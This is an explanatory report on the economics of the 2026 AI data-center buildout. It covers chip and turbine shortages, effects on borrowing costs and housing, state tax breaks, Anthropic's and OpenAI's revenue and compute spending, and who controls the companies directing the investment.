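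Phone buyers may have to wait longer than AI companies for relief. Nearly all memory makers' new investment is going into HBM, and IDC expects the capacity that opens in 2028 to serve AI and servers first. New HBM factories could help phone buyers by freeing older ones to make ordinary memory if AI orders grow more slowly than capacity. For 2027, EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports forecasts of smaller DRAM price increases each quarter, which compound to between 8% and 31% over the year.

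SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects the memory chip shortage to last until the end of 2030. He sees no sign of a glut and thinks demand would decline slowly in any downturn, according to 金融界's *SK海力士CEO：内存芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026). Kwak can see the company's orders, and customers have signed long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. But he has an interest in persuading buyers to sign more. Investors seem less confident, since by late October the company's shares had fallen by about half from their mid-year peak.

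Past shortages give manufacturers some reason to doubt that high demand will last. Memory makers expanded during the pandemic boom in PC sales, then prices fell so far that SK Hynix lost money in 2023. S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026) compares current turbine orders with those of the last great boom, which also collapsed within a few years. *The AI Race Sparks Unprecedented Demand for Gas Turbines* (2025) notes that memories of such crashes make manufacturers cautious. The fear of a glut can therefore prolong a shortage. SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, a third more than in 2025 but less than half of its operating profit in the third quarter alone.

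A chip glut would make phones cheaper again and leave chipmakers' shareholders with the losses, but it wouldn't compensate someone who had to do without a phone in 2027.

### Needs and conveniences

A delayed transformer can do more harm than a more expensive games console, because a hospital may have to postpone opening a ward while it waits, whereas the family loses some entertainment. Phones can be entertainment or a necessity. For many people a cheap phone is their only computer, and they use it to bank, find work and get medical advice. A $40 price increase is eight days' income for someone who earns $5 a day, but less than an hour and a half's pay for someone who earns $30 an hour.

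The shortage is worst for poorer buyers. Manufacturers shipped 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, but shipments of these phones fell by almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. For 2027, IDC expects total phone shipments to fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but only 3% in the United States, where buyers choose more premium phones and can often pay in installments.

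High component prices hurt cheap products most, however badly people need them. If memory prices quadruple, a $1 million hospital scanner containing $2,000 of memory costs $6,000 (0.6%) more to make, which the manufacturer can easily pay. A $90 phone containing $15 of memory costs $45 more to make, which is half the phone's price. Buyers are less able to get a turbine by paying a little more, because manufacturers have already sold most of their production slots for the next few years. GE Vernova has said it will charge extra for earlier delivery, which favors a rich data center developer over a small utility even if the utility's customers need the power more.

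## Checking whether the money is drawn away from other uses

The opportunity cost of a purchase is the best alternative the buyer gives up. Critics of the buildout usually describe its opportunity cost as homes, medicine or food. Whether anyone would have paid for those things instead is a separate question, and much of the evidence on it concerns interest rates.

### What else the money could buy

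Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026) puts the big technology companies' capital investment since the start of the AI boom at $1 trillion. It argues that the money could have gone to housing, lifesaving drugs, renewable energy or public infrastructure. The article doesn't estimate the cost of these alternatives, but $1 trillion would build roughly 2.5 million homes at $400,000 each. Published estimates of the cost of ending world hunger range from under $10 billion to over $250 billion a year, depending on what they count. Even the highest is little more than a third of what the four main hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

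The argument is stronger when those making it explain who would spend the money differently. Yau and colleagues propose a National Investment Authority to direct money to public projects, and they treat the speed of the buildout as proof that governments and companies can build quickly when they want to. Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI* cites Bloomberg figures showing that four companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while 21 other large companies, including the biggest American carmakers, railroads and defense contractors, planned to spend $180 billion between them. A few boards therefore decide how a large part of the country's investment is used.

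The usual reply is that canceling a data center wouldn't send the money to a housing agency. The company would probably put it into another business project or return it to shareholders through dividends or share buybacks. Microsoft kept buying back shares even in a quarter when it spent $45 billion on capital expenditure, according to Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom*. A government could tax the money to build homes, but it could also do that while the buildout continues. The $1 trillion shows what a rich society could afford, but not that anyone lost a home because of the buildout.

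When a company spends money, the money also passes to someone else, and only the work and materials it buys are used up. So it's better to ask what the workers and materials that data centers take would otherwise have produced. By that measure, the competition with housing is much smaller than the headline sums. Census Bureau figures cited by Inc. Russia put spending on data center construction at an annual rate of $96.5 billion in September 2026, or about 0.3% of a $31 trillion economy. Most of the other money buys equipment, much of it from Asia, and chip workers in Taiwan wouldn't otherwise be building houses in the United States.

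Once (2026) reports a warning from the consulting firm Oxford Economics that the buildout could leave American homebuilders short of construction workers. This is a forecast, though the article's headline, *Data center construction is draining homebuilders' skilled workforce*, makes it sound as if it has already happened.

### How crowding out works

Data centers can also affect homebuilders by making borrowing more expensive, even when the two don't compete for workers or materials. This is a form of crowding out, which happens when one kind of investment reduces another by raising the cost of borrowing, materials or labor. The effect through borrowing happens in several steps.

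For years the hyperscalers mostly paid for data centers out of profits, so they didn't need lenders. According to *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026), their capital expenditure was close to 100% of the cash their businesses brought in by September 2026. To spend more, they have to raise money elsewhere, and they do so largely by selling bonds, which are loans that investors can trade. An investor who buys Amazon's bonds has less money left for other bonds, such as US Treasury bonds. The government then has to offer a higher yield, or annual return, to attract enough buyers. Mortgage rates tend to follow the yield on 10-year Treasury bonds, so homebuyers pay more too. Some of them decide not to buy, and builders start fewer homes.

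Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, reports market analyst Ed Yardeni's explanation of why AI companies' borrowing raises the government's borrowing costs. Investors normally demand a bigger premium over Treasury yields when companies sell a lot of bonds. They wanted AI companies' bonds so much that the premium barely grew, so Treasury yields rose instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called some of the companies' borrowing "almost yield-agnostic" because they expect such high returns. A company that expects to earn 20% on a data center will borrow at 6% as readily as at 5%, but a developer who expects to earn 7% on an apartment building may not.

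The buildout can also draw money away from other uses through the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. AI companies' orders raise the price of chips and other goods, which adds to inflation, and the Fed raises interest rates to bring inflation down. *Markets and the Fed Are Trying to Cool the AI Boom* (Sen, 2026) quotes two senior Fed officials who said in the autumn that the AI boom was pushing up goods prices. The Fed had raised its main rate by a quarter of a percentage point in September, to 3.75–4%.

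Banks create new deposits when they lend, so there is no fixed pool of money to invest. Some analysts therefore think it is a mistake to say that AI draws money away from other uses. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) makes this point about deposits, but also accepts that investors will hold only so many long-term bonds at a given price. AI companies are adding to the supply. According to De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, published by the Dallas Fed, the companies sell long-term bonds directly. They also use contracts called swaps to turn variable-rate private loans into fixed-rate ones, which leaves other investors with more of the risk that long-term rates will change.

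### Borrowing and interest rates in 2026

AI companies have certainly borrowed more. The totals differ mainly because some cover the bonds of five companies and others cover all kinds of AI-related debt.

| Borrowing | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds from five hyperscalers, yearly average, 2020–2024 | $28 billion | Roytburg |
| Bonds from five hyperscalers, 2025 | $121 billion | Roytburg |
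| Bonds from five hyperscalers, 2026 so far | $222 billion | HeadTopics |
| AI-related debt worldwide, 2026 (Morgan Stanley forecast) | nearly $570 billion | Roytburg |
| Technology companies' borrowing, 2027 (Goldman Sachs forecast) | $1.2 trillion | The Straits Times |

The $222 billion figure comes from the Bank for International Settlements, as reported in HeadTopics' *AI borrowing boom adds to higher interest costs for governments and households*. AI accounts for a quarter of corporate bond sales, up from 4% two years ago, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets*.

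Interest rates have risen as well. The 10-year Treasury yield passed 5.3% in early October, its highest since 2002. Lebanon24's *طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي تزاحم الاقتصاد الأميركي وترفع كلفة الاقتراض* puts the 30-year mortgage rate at about 7.4% that month, compared with about 6% before the war with Iran began in February. On a $300,000 mortgage, that raises the monthly payment by $278, from $1,799 to $2,077.

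Economists disagree about how much of the rise in yields is due to AI. Fed chair Kevin Warsh named the hyperscalers as one of three causes, along with a stronger economy and the war, and said "the competition for capital is real." The investment firm PIMCO thinks the war and changed expectations of Fed policy explain most of the rise, while many bond investors blame the federal deficit. The deficit is on track to reach $2 trillion this fiscal year, more than three times the forecast for AI borrowing. But it was already huge before 2026, so it explains why yields are high better than why they suddenly rose.

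The timing counts somewhat against AI as the main cause. *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), from the financial data company MSCI, dates the acceleration in AI bond sales to the fall of 2025, yet mortgage rates were still around 6% several months later. MSCI also notes that investors have begun to demand higher premiums on hyperscalers' bonds. As these bonds become less like Treasury bonds, the two compete less directly. The premiums also give the companies some reason to borrow less, though many seem willing to pay them.

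If AI borrowing caused even a modest share of the rise in mortgage rates, it would cost some households more than data centers add to their electricity bills. No study has measured that share, but suppose it is a quarter of a percentage point of the 1.4-point increase. A household taking out the $300,000 mortgage would then pay about $50 more a month, while data centers plausibly add $2 to $6 to a typical electricity bill. Households that already have a fixed-rate mortgage would pay nothing extra, and savers would earn more.

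The clearest sign of crowding out is which companies still borrow when yields rise. Vossos reports in *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* that for a decade companies with good credit sold fewer bonds when yields rose. In 2026, however, American corporate bond sales reached $1.69 trillion by October, about 30% more than a year earlier, even as average yields rose by about 1.2 percentage points to 5.97%. Most companies outside AI still hold back. In one October week, companies sold $11.4 billion of bonds, less than half of the $25 billion to $30 billion that dealers had expected. GlobeSt (2026) describes a milder effect on commercial property, where borrowers can still get money but may have to offer lenders better terms.

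Borrowers outside the United States face some of this pressure. Alphabet's first Australian dollar bonds, sold in August, had terms of 10 and 20 years. Adam Donaldson of Commonwealth Bank told HeadTopics that Australian governments borrow for the same terms, so Alphabet competes with them directly.

### Housing and manufacturing

Investment outside AI has been weak. *Atlantic*, Вести.ru's summary of an article in The Atlantic, reports that spending on data center construction rose 56% in a year. Over the same period, construction spending fell 10% for homes and retail property, 24% for factories and 13% for schools and other educational buildings. In October, *Homebuilder sentiment is at a 14-year low* (Irwin, 2026) linked builders' gloom to AI's demand for capital and the Fed's rate increases.

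Ma (2026), in *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone*, reports that American spending on data centers and information-processing equipment now exceeds investment in housing. That equipment includes medical instruments and photocopiers, so the figure covers much more than AI. The fact that this spending has overtaken housing investment also isn't evidence that it reduced housing investment.

Other causes explain much of the weakness. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, a study for the bank ING, Knightley blames the housing slump on high mortgage rates and on prices that rose too far after the pandemic. Factory building surged under a 2022 law that subsidized chip plants, then fell back as the subsidies ended. Manufacturers also face tariffs. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, acknowledged this in *Prepared Testimony and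 Statement for the Record* (2026), where she warned senators about crowding out.

Business investment outside technology fell year over year for six straight quarters, and Knightley thinks technology spending effectively displaced it. But the decline began at the end of 2024, well before hyperscalers' borrowing surged, and ended in the second quarter of 2026, when they were borrowing at a record pace. If AI debt were the main cause, the decline should have started later and continued. Data centers may have reduced other investment by taking workers and equipment. Higher interest rates may still reduce it further, since builders and manufacturers plan projects many months ahead.

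AI borrowing has probably made mortgages somewhat more expensive, and some people have probably delayed or given up buying a home as a result, but nobody has shown how many.

### Whether the spending holds up the economy

Noah Smith warns in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* that a ban would cost jobs and retirement savings. He assumes that American growth depends on the buildout. To test that, economists have to subtract imports from AI investment, because gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. If an American company buys $100 million of servers and $80 million of that pays for imported parts, investment rises by $100 million, net exports fall by $80 million, and GDP rises by only $20 million. AI-related products made up 23% of all American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

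| Contribution of AI-related investment to US growth | Before subtracting net imports | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fed economists, last quarter of 2025 | 0.75 percentage points | 0.14 percentage points |
| Fed economists, first quarter of 2026 | 1.18 percentage points | 0.73 percentage points |
| Knightley, year to the second quarter of 2026 | 44% of growth | 36% of growth |

The Fed economists' estimates use a method from *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, so by their estimate AI accounted for about 35% of growth, close to Knightley's estimate. Both estimates are probably somewhat high because national accounts have no category for AI, so the researchers count all business software and all computers, including ordinary office machines. Soto and colleagues also include power facilities that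 serve other customers.

Some estimates are lower. The research firm Capital Economics thinks AI added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and will add roughly the same in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. Fortune (2026) reports a similar estimate from another forecaster: 0.3 points of the 2.5% average growth in the first three quarters of 2025. AI investment has therefore probably supplied between an eighth and a third of recent growth. Much higher figures, such as the economist Jason Furman's estimate of 92% for the first half of 2025, don't subtract imports.

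Capital Economics estimates that a 10% fall in AI spending would take about 0.1 percentage points off growth. If the effect grew in proportion, a complete halt would take off about 1 point, nearly half the growth rate in early 2026. That would be serious, but not enough by itself to cause a recession.

Falling share prices could do as much harm. Knightley estimates that gains in household wealth since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 have added about $144 billion a year to consumer spending, or 0.44% of GDP. The estimate attributes all of those gains to AI, which is generous. But a study cited in Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* attributes about half of 2025's consumption growth to rising wealth. Smith's warning about savings is reasonable, although the richest fifth of households by income hold 72% of American wealth and the poorest three-fifths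 hold 15%. Most of the losses would fall on people who could afford them, but a retiree with a small fund might be hurt more.

The claims that the buildout crowds out housing and that it holds up the economy partly contradict each other. If many electricians, factories and savings would otherwise be idle, data centers add to the economy and take little from other uses. If nearly all of them would be in use anyway, data centers draw them from other work, and halting construction would free them. The Fed was raising rates in September 2026 partly because the economy was strong, which suggests that fewer resources were idle than Smith's argument requires. In that case, a gradual slowdown in data-center construction could lower interest rates and help homebuilders, but a sudden ban would still put people out of work, because a crew in West Texas can't immediately start building apartments in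 Boston.

### Tax exemptions

The opportunity-cost argument is most convincing for public money, because a state that forgoes tax on data centers could have used the revenue to fund schools or cut other taxes. More than 30 American states offer data centers tax breaks, usually by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Where the sales tax is 6%, a company that buys $1 billion of servers saves $60 million. It may save as much again when it replaces them about six years later.

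Virginia's legislative auditors put the cost of the state's sales tax exemption for data centers at $928 million in fiscal year 2023, or about $22 a month per household. Texas expected its own exemption to cost about $1 billion in 2025. Virginia would have collected the $928 million only if the companies had built there without the exemption. If half of them would have gone elsewhere, the state lost half that amount.

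The Cornell researchers who studied grid costs also estimated that each dollar of data-center incentives yields about $180 of worker income in California but only about $2 in Virginia. California's ratio is probably so high because the state gives data centers little, not because its data centers employ unusually many people. The income goes to workers, and at Virginia's top income tax rate of 5.75%, the state would collect about 12 cents of that $2. Counties can collect more because many of them tax the servers as property. Loudoun County raises a large part of its budget that way. A county can therefore profit from a tax exemption that costs the rest of the state money.

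Yau and colleagues calculate that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025. Some of that tax may be delayed rather than permanently lost, because a company that deducts the cost of its equipment immediately has less to deduct later. Many of the tax rules involved also benefit companies that have nothing to do with AI.

### Who loses if demand disappoints

If customers don't buy enough computing, shareholders lose first. A bond investor quoted in City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* said an AI bust would hurt the shares of companies such as Alphabet and Meta, but their debts would probably remain safe. These companies' older businesses bring in enough cash to pay lenders.

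Smaller companies that rent out AI computing have no such protection. CoreWeave, one of these companies, issued debt in September that was trading at 67 cents on the dollar by November, according to Mint, so investors already expected trouble. The buildout also depends heavily on a few customers. West told the Senate that OpenAI had promised more than $1 trillion to other AI companies and chipmakers, including $300 billion to Oracle. If OpenAI couldn't pay, Oracle would still owe the money it had borrowed to build.

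Some of the debt is hard to trace. Technology companies often set up a separate legal entity to borrow for a data center, which keeps the debt off their own accounts. Many of these entities borrow from private credit funds, which raise money from pension schemes and insurers, so losses could reach people who have never bought technology shares.

Electricity customers could lose too. Asa Watten, whose study found that data centers lowered rates until 2024, said that prices could rise if utilities build for demand that doesn't arrive (Rogelberg, 2026, *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*). In the earlier example, a utility takes on $300 million a year of new fixed costs for a data center. If the data center then closes and pays nothing more, the remaining customers have to cover all $1.3 billion of fixed costs, and a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month pays $170,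 $30 more than before the data center came. Minimum payments and deposits in large-load tariffs can prevent some of this if the data center's owner still has the money.

### The railway and telecoms booms

The forecasting firm TS Lombard expects the United States to spend about 2% of its GDP on AI infrastructure in 2026 (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). The firm thinks the buildout will become the largest infrastructure project in American history. The Straits Times reports that AI companies will borrow more in 2026, adjusted for inflation, than American railroads did during their 19th-century boom.

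Those comparisons are in dollars, but the American economy is now many times larger than it was in the 1800s, so a share of national income better shows how much a country gives up. By commonly cited estimates, American railroad investment peaked at around 6% of GDP, and British railway investment reached about 7% in 1847. The telecoms boom that ended around 2000 reached little more than 1%. By that measure, the AI buildout is larger than the telecoms boom but about a third the size of the railway booms, although AI spending is still growing.

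The railway boom and the fiber-optic boom of the 1990s ruined many investors but left behind assets that people kept using. Trains ran for decades on tracks whose first owners had gone bankrupt, and the surplus cable later made internet service cheaper. An AI bust would leave less, because most of the money goes to servers and networking equipment that last only about six years, although the buildings, substations and power lines last for decades.

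## Finding out whom the computing serves and who directs the spending

AI servers have short lives, so the buildout is worth its cost only if people get good use from them soon. Applying the purpose test means following sales from chipmakers and data centers, through AI companies, to the last buyer, who still appears to be a person in nearly every case. But customers pay for only part of the buildout. Investors pay for the rest, and a small number of founders and executives decide how much to spend.

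### Customers and revenue

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the largest companies that mainly sell AI. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks and investor presentations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | $0.4 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.1 billion |
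| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, 2025 | $8.1 billion | about $21 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO*. OpenAI's revenue for 2024 and 2025 comes from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) draws on leaked audited accounts that he says the Financial Times verified. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* takes OpenAI's unpublished third-quarter results from investor documents that The Wall Street Journal had seen.

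Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a business buys $100 of Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and treats Amazon's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share of sales through partners. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source who thinks OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6–10%. Even a 10% reduction would leave Anthropic with $15.3 billion for the third quarter, well ahead of OpenAI.

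Run rates cause more confusion. A run rate is usually the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, not money already earned. News reports in September gave OpenAI a run rate of nearly $70 billion, but in October the company put it at about $50 billion. Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи* (2026) describes the October figure as about $20 billion less than the company had told investors a month earlier. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), the $70 billion was a projection for the end of the year.

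The quarterly total supports the lower figure. A run rate of $50 billion means sales of about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves $5.8 billion for July and August. A run rate of $70 billion would leave only $4.2 billion for those two months, a slower pace than in the second quarter.

Cloud companies also sell computing to other businesses, and much of that is unrelated to AI. Amazon Web Services had revenue of about $108 billion in 2024, before most of the buildout. Adding cloud revenue to AI companies' revenue would count some money twice, because customers pay Anthropic, which then pays Amazon.

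### What people get from it

ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. In mid-2025, researchers from OpenAI and Harvard found that about 73% of messages from consumer accounts were unrelated to work. People mostly wanted practical advice, information or help with writing.

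Businesses now provide most of OpenAI's revenue, and they have long been Anthropic's main customers. More than 11,900 businesses spent at least $100,000 on Claude in the year to September 2026. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from companies that use Claude to write software and do office work, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). These companies depend on customers of their own. For example, a bank that uses Claude to improve its app still needs people to open accounts.

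Sales figures don't include the extra amount users would have been willing to pay above the price. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this value for 2024 by asking Americans to choose between using generative AI for a month and giving it up for a sum of money. On average, users wanted $98 to give it up for the month. For about 82 million adult users, that comes to $97 billion a year, more than 20 times what OpenAI and Anthropic together earned worldwide that year.

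The estimate is rough because people's answers to such offers can depend on the wording and on what they would use instead. It is also out of date, since far more people use AI now, and it leaves out the higher electricity costs of people who don't use AI, such as many households in West Virginia.

Business spending is also weaker evidence of human benefit than personal spending. The AI Now Institute argues in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that employers and governments mostly use AI on people who can't refuse it, for instance in hiring or immigration enforcement. If an employer buys software to watch its staff more closely, the sale counts as revenue just like a subscription that someone chose for themselves. Such software still serves the employer's purposes, so it isn't evidence of a production web, but the staff may be worse off.

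### How much computing goes to customers

AI companies also use computing to develop their next models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including roughly $5 billion for research and development. Anthropic's accounts allow a more recent estimate for that company.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and related infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most $2.38 billion of it, or 27%, went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Up to another $640 million, or 7%, went to serving free users, and at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Tom's Hardware estimated the last two amounts because Anthropic doesn't publish the full split.

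The share for paying customers had been as high as 44% a year earlier. It fell even though revenue rose 14-fold, because revenue grew much faster than the cost of serving customers. Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying that cost, up from 12 cents.

Anthropic can still be serving people while spending two-thirds of its computing on development. A drug company may spend years on a medicine before anyone takes it, and the research serves patients if the medicine works. But Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand from customers than it could meet, so it could have served more of them by doing less research. It gave up some present sales to develop future models, and that choice will have served people if they find those models useful.

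The split could be very different at other companies. Google and Meta also run AI models to rank search results and choose advertisements for billions of users, and neither publishes a comparable figure. Shares of spending also differ from shares of electricity, since a company may pay much more for the same computing under one contract than under another.

### AI agents and sales between AI companies

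AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do part of the work of developing AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May. In September it said Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26% figure, so the figure needs an independent check.

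Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI systems develop better AI systems. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise, which is the kind of pressure Critch described. But Anthropic still sells its models to people and to companies that people own, so the purpose test depends more on who uses the results than on how much of the laboratory's work is automated.

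Some of the trade between AI companies looks circular. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). In turn, Anthropic has promised to buy at least $110 billion of computing from Amazon and about $114.5 billion from Google.

If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company, and the AI company spends it all on the cloud company's computing, the cloud company's revenue rises by $10 billion even though nobody outside the two companies has bought anything. If much of the industry's revenue came from such deals, it would be a poor measure of how many people want AI.

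Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, almost twice what it spent on computing. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue over the first nine months of the year. If some of them are young companies that spend investors' money on Claude, part of that revenue depends indirectly on investors. OpenAI relies on investors much more directly, since it lost more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter.

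There is no well-documented case of a company that buys and sells through AI agents and has no human customers at the end of the chain. In November, OpenAI introduced tools that let companies use agents to deal with prospective customers. A person's own agent might one day agree on a purchase with a company's agent, but the person would still receive the goods, so the sale would pass the purpose test.

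### Comparing revenue with the yearly cost

People often compare one year's AI revenue with one year's capital expenditure. This makes the gap look larger than it is, because equipment that lasts six years can earn money for six years. Accountants therefore spread its cost over its useful life, as depreciation.

If the four main hyperscalers spend $725 billion in 2026 and everything they buy lasts six years, depreciation on those purchases will be about $121 billion a year. If 65% of the money buys equipment that lasts six years, as at Alphabet, and the rest buys buildings and other assets that last 20 years on average, the figure falls to about $91 billion.

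At their third-quarter pace, Anthropic and OpenAI together have sales of $108 billion a year, which roughly matches the yearly depreciation on what the four hyperscalers buy in 2026. This comparison is only a guide to scale, because the two companies have other costs, such as wages, and rent some computing from other providers. The hyperscalers also use some of the equipment for work unrelated to AI.

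Each year's spending also adds to depreciation. The roughly $400 billion that the largest technology companies spent in 2025 adds about $67 billion a year if it buys assets that last six years. If the hyperscalers kept spending $725 billion a year on such assets, depreciation would reach $725 billion a year after six years. They would also have to pay for electricity and staff, and give investors a return. They can therefore keep the buildout going at its present size only if AI sales grow several-fold or AI helps them earn much more from their older businesses.

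### What investors are paying for

Shareholders and lenders cover the part of the cost that customers don't yet pay. Builders and chipmakers spend that money on materials and labor now, while investors hope that future customers will repay them. Some of the computing is therefore built for customers who may never buy it.

OpenAI's forecasts show how large that part is. From 2026 to 2030, the company expects revenue of $840 billion and plans to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* (2026). If the forecasts are right, customers will pay for about 75% of the spending and investors will have to supply the other $278 billion. The revenue forecast assumes that yearly revenue will rise from $36 billion to $350 billion.

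Early in the plan, OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, well above its earlier forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). It also expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026).

Anthropic loses much less money, but by the end of September it had agreed to pay about $901 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. About $71 billion of that is due within 12 months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Earlier counts were lower because they left out some contracts or came from an earlier version of the prospectus. For example, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave $417 billion for future leases alone.

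Most of the contracts require Anthropic to pay whether or not it uses the computing, although it can leave a large one with SpaceX's AI business on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. If revenue fell by 30% from its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $48 billion a year, $23 billion less than the payments due. It had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, so it could survive a bad year. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that Anthropic will eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars a year in revenue to recoup the spending.

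Investors think such sums are possible because they compare AI with the world's payroll rather than with software sales. Anthropic valued the work that office and professional workers did worldwide in 2025 at about $40 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. One percent of that would be $400 billion a year.

Businesses might pay part of that $400 billion with money they previously spent on wages. The services would still reach people, but workers who lost their jobs could afford less of everything unless they owned shares or received public support. So even if every chain of purchases ended with a paying customer, the buildout could leave some people unable to buy what they need. This is one of the two ways a shortage could arise in Critch's story, and it wouldn't require machines to escape anyone's control.

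### Who directs the companies

Christiano's objection to Critch's story concerns companies that serve their shareholders, so it matters that most shareholders at several of the companies can't direct them now.

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta but controls about 60% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each while most others carry one. Outside shareholders have repeatedly supported proposals to give every share one vote, but Zuckerberg has been able to defeat them. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes through similar shares.

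But founder control doesn't explain the size of the buildout. Amazon and Microsoft give each share one vote, yet Amazon plans to spend more than any other hyperscaler in 2026, and Microsoft plans to spend more than Meta. Either their shareholders accept the spending, or ordinary voting rights give scattered investors too little power to stop it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The seven founders together control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters, though they own about 10% of the company.

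Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would make it a weaker check on the founders than it appears. The founders' special share and the trust's shares carry no right to any profit. This arrangement lets the people in control put safety ahead of shareholders' returns. It also leaves investors who think Anthropic has ordered too much computing with little they can do except sell.

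Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit parent appoints the board of its for-profit company. An earlier dispute suggests that formal control can matter less than it appears, because people without legal authority decided the outcome. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days.

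Shareholders who can't outvote founders can still sell, and a falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money or pay employees in shares. In October 2022 Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in a day after it reported weak results and plans for heavy spending. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had enough votes to ignore the fall, but within months Meta had cut thousands of jobs and lowered its planned capital expenditure for 2023 from $34–39 billion to $30–33 billion.

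Investors have reacted to bad news about AI demand. Oracle's shares fell 7.7% and CoreWeave's fell 7.4% after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its internal targets, according to The Next Web. OpenAI disputed the report. In the autumn of 2026, prospective buyers cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from as much as $2 trillion to $1.2–1.3 trillion, partly because technology shares had fallen. But Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading in November.

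These reactions show that investors still distinguish between good and bad prospects, which fits Christiano's view better than Critch's. But some of the money comes from people who make no such judgment, such as those who save for retirement through index funds and help pay for data centers without deciding to. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that, by the end of the year, index funds will buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered.

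### Share price and shareholders' interests

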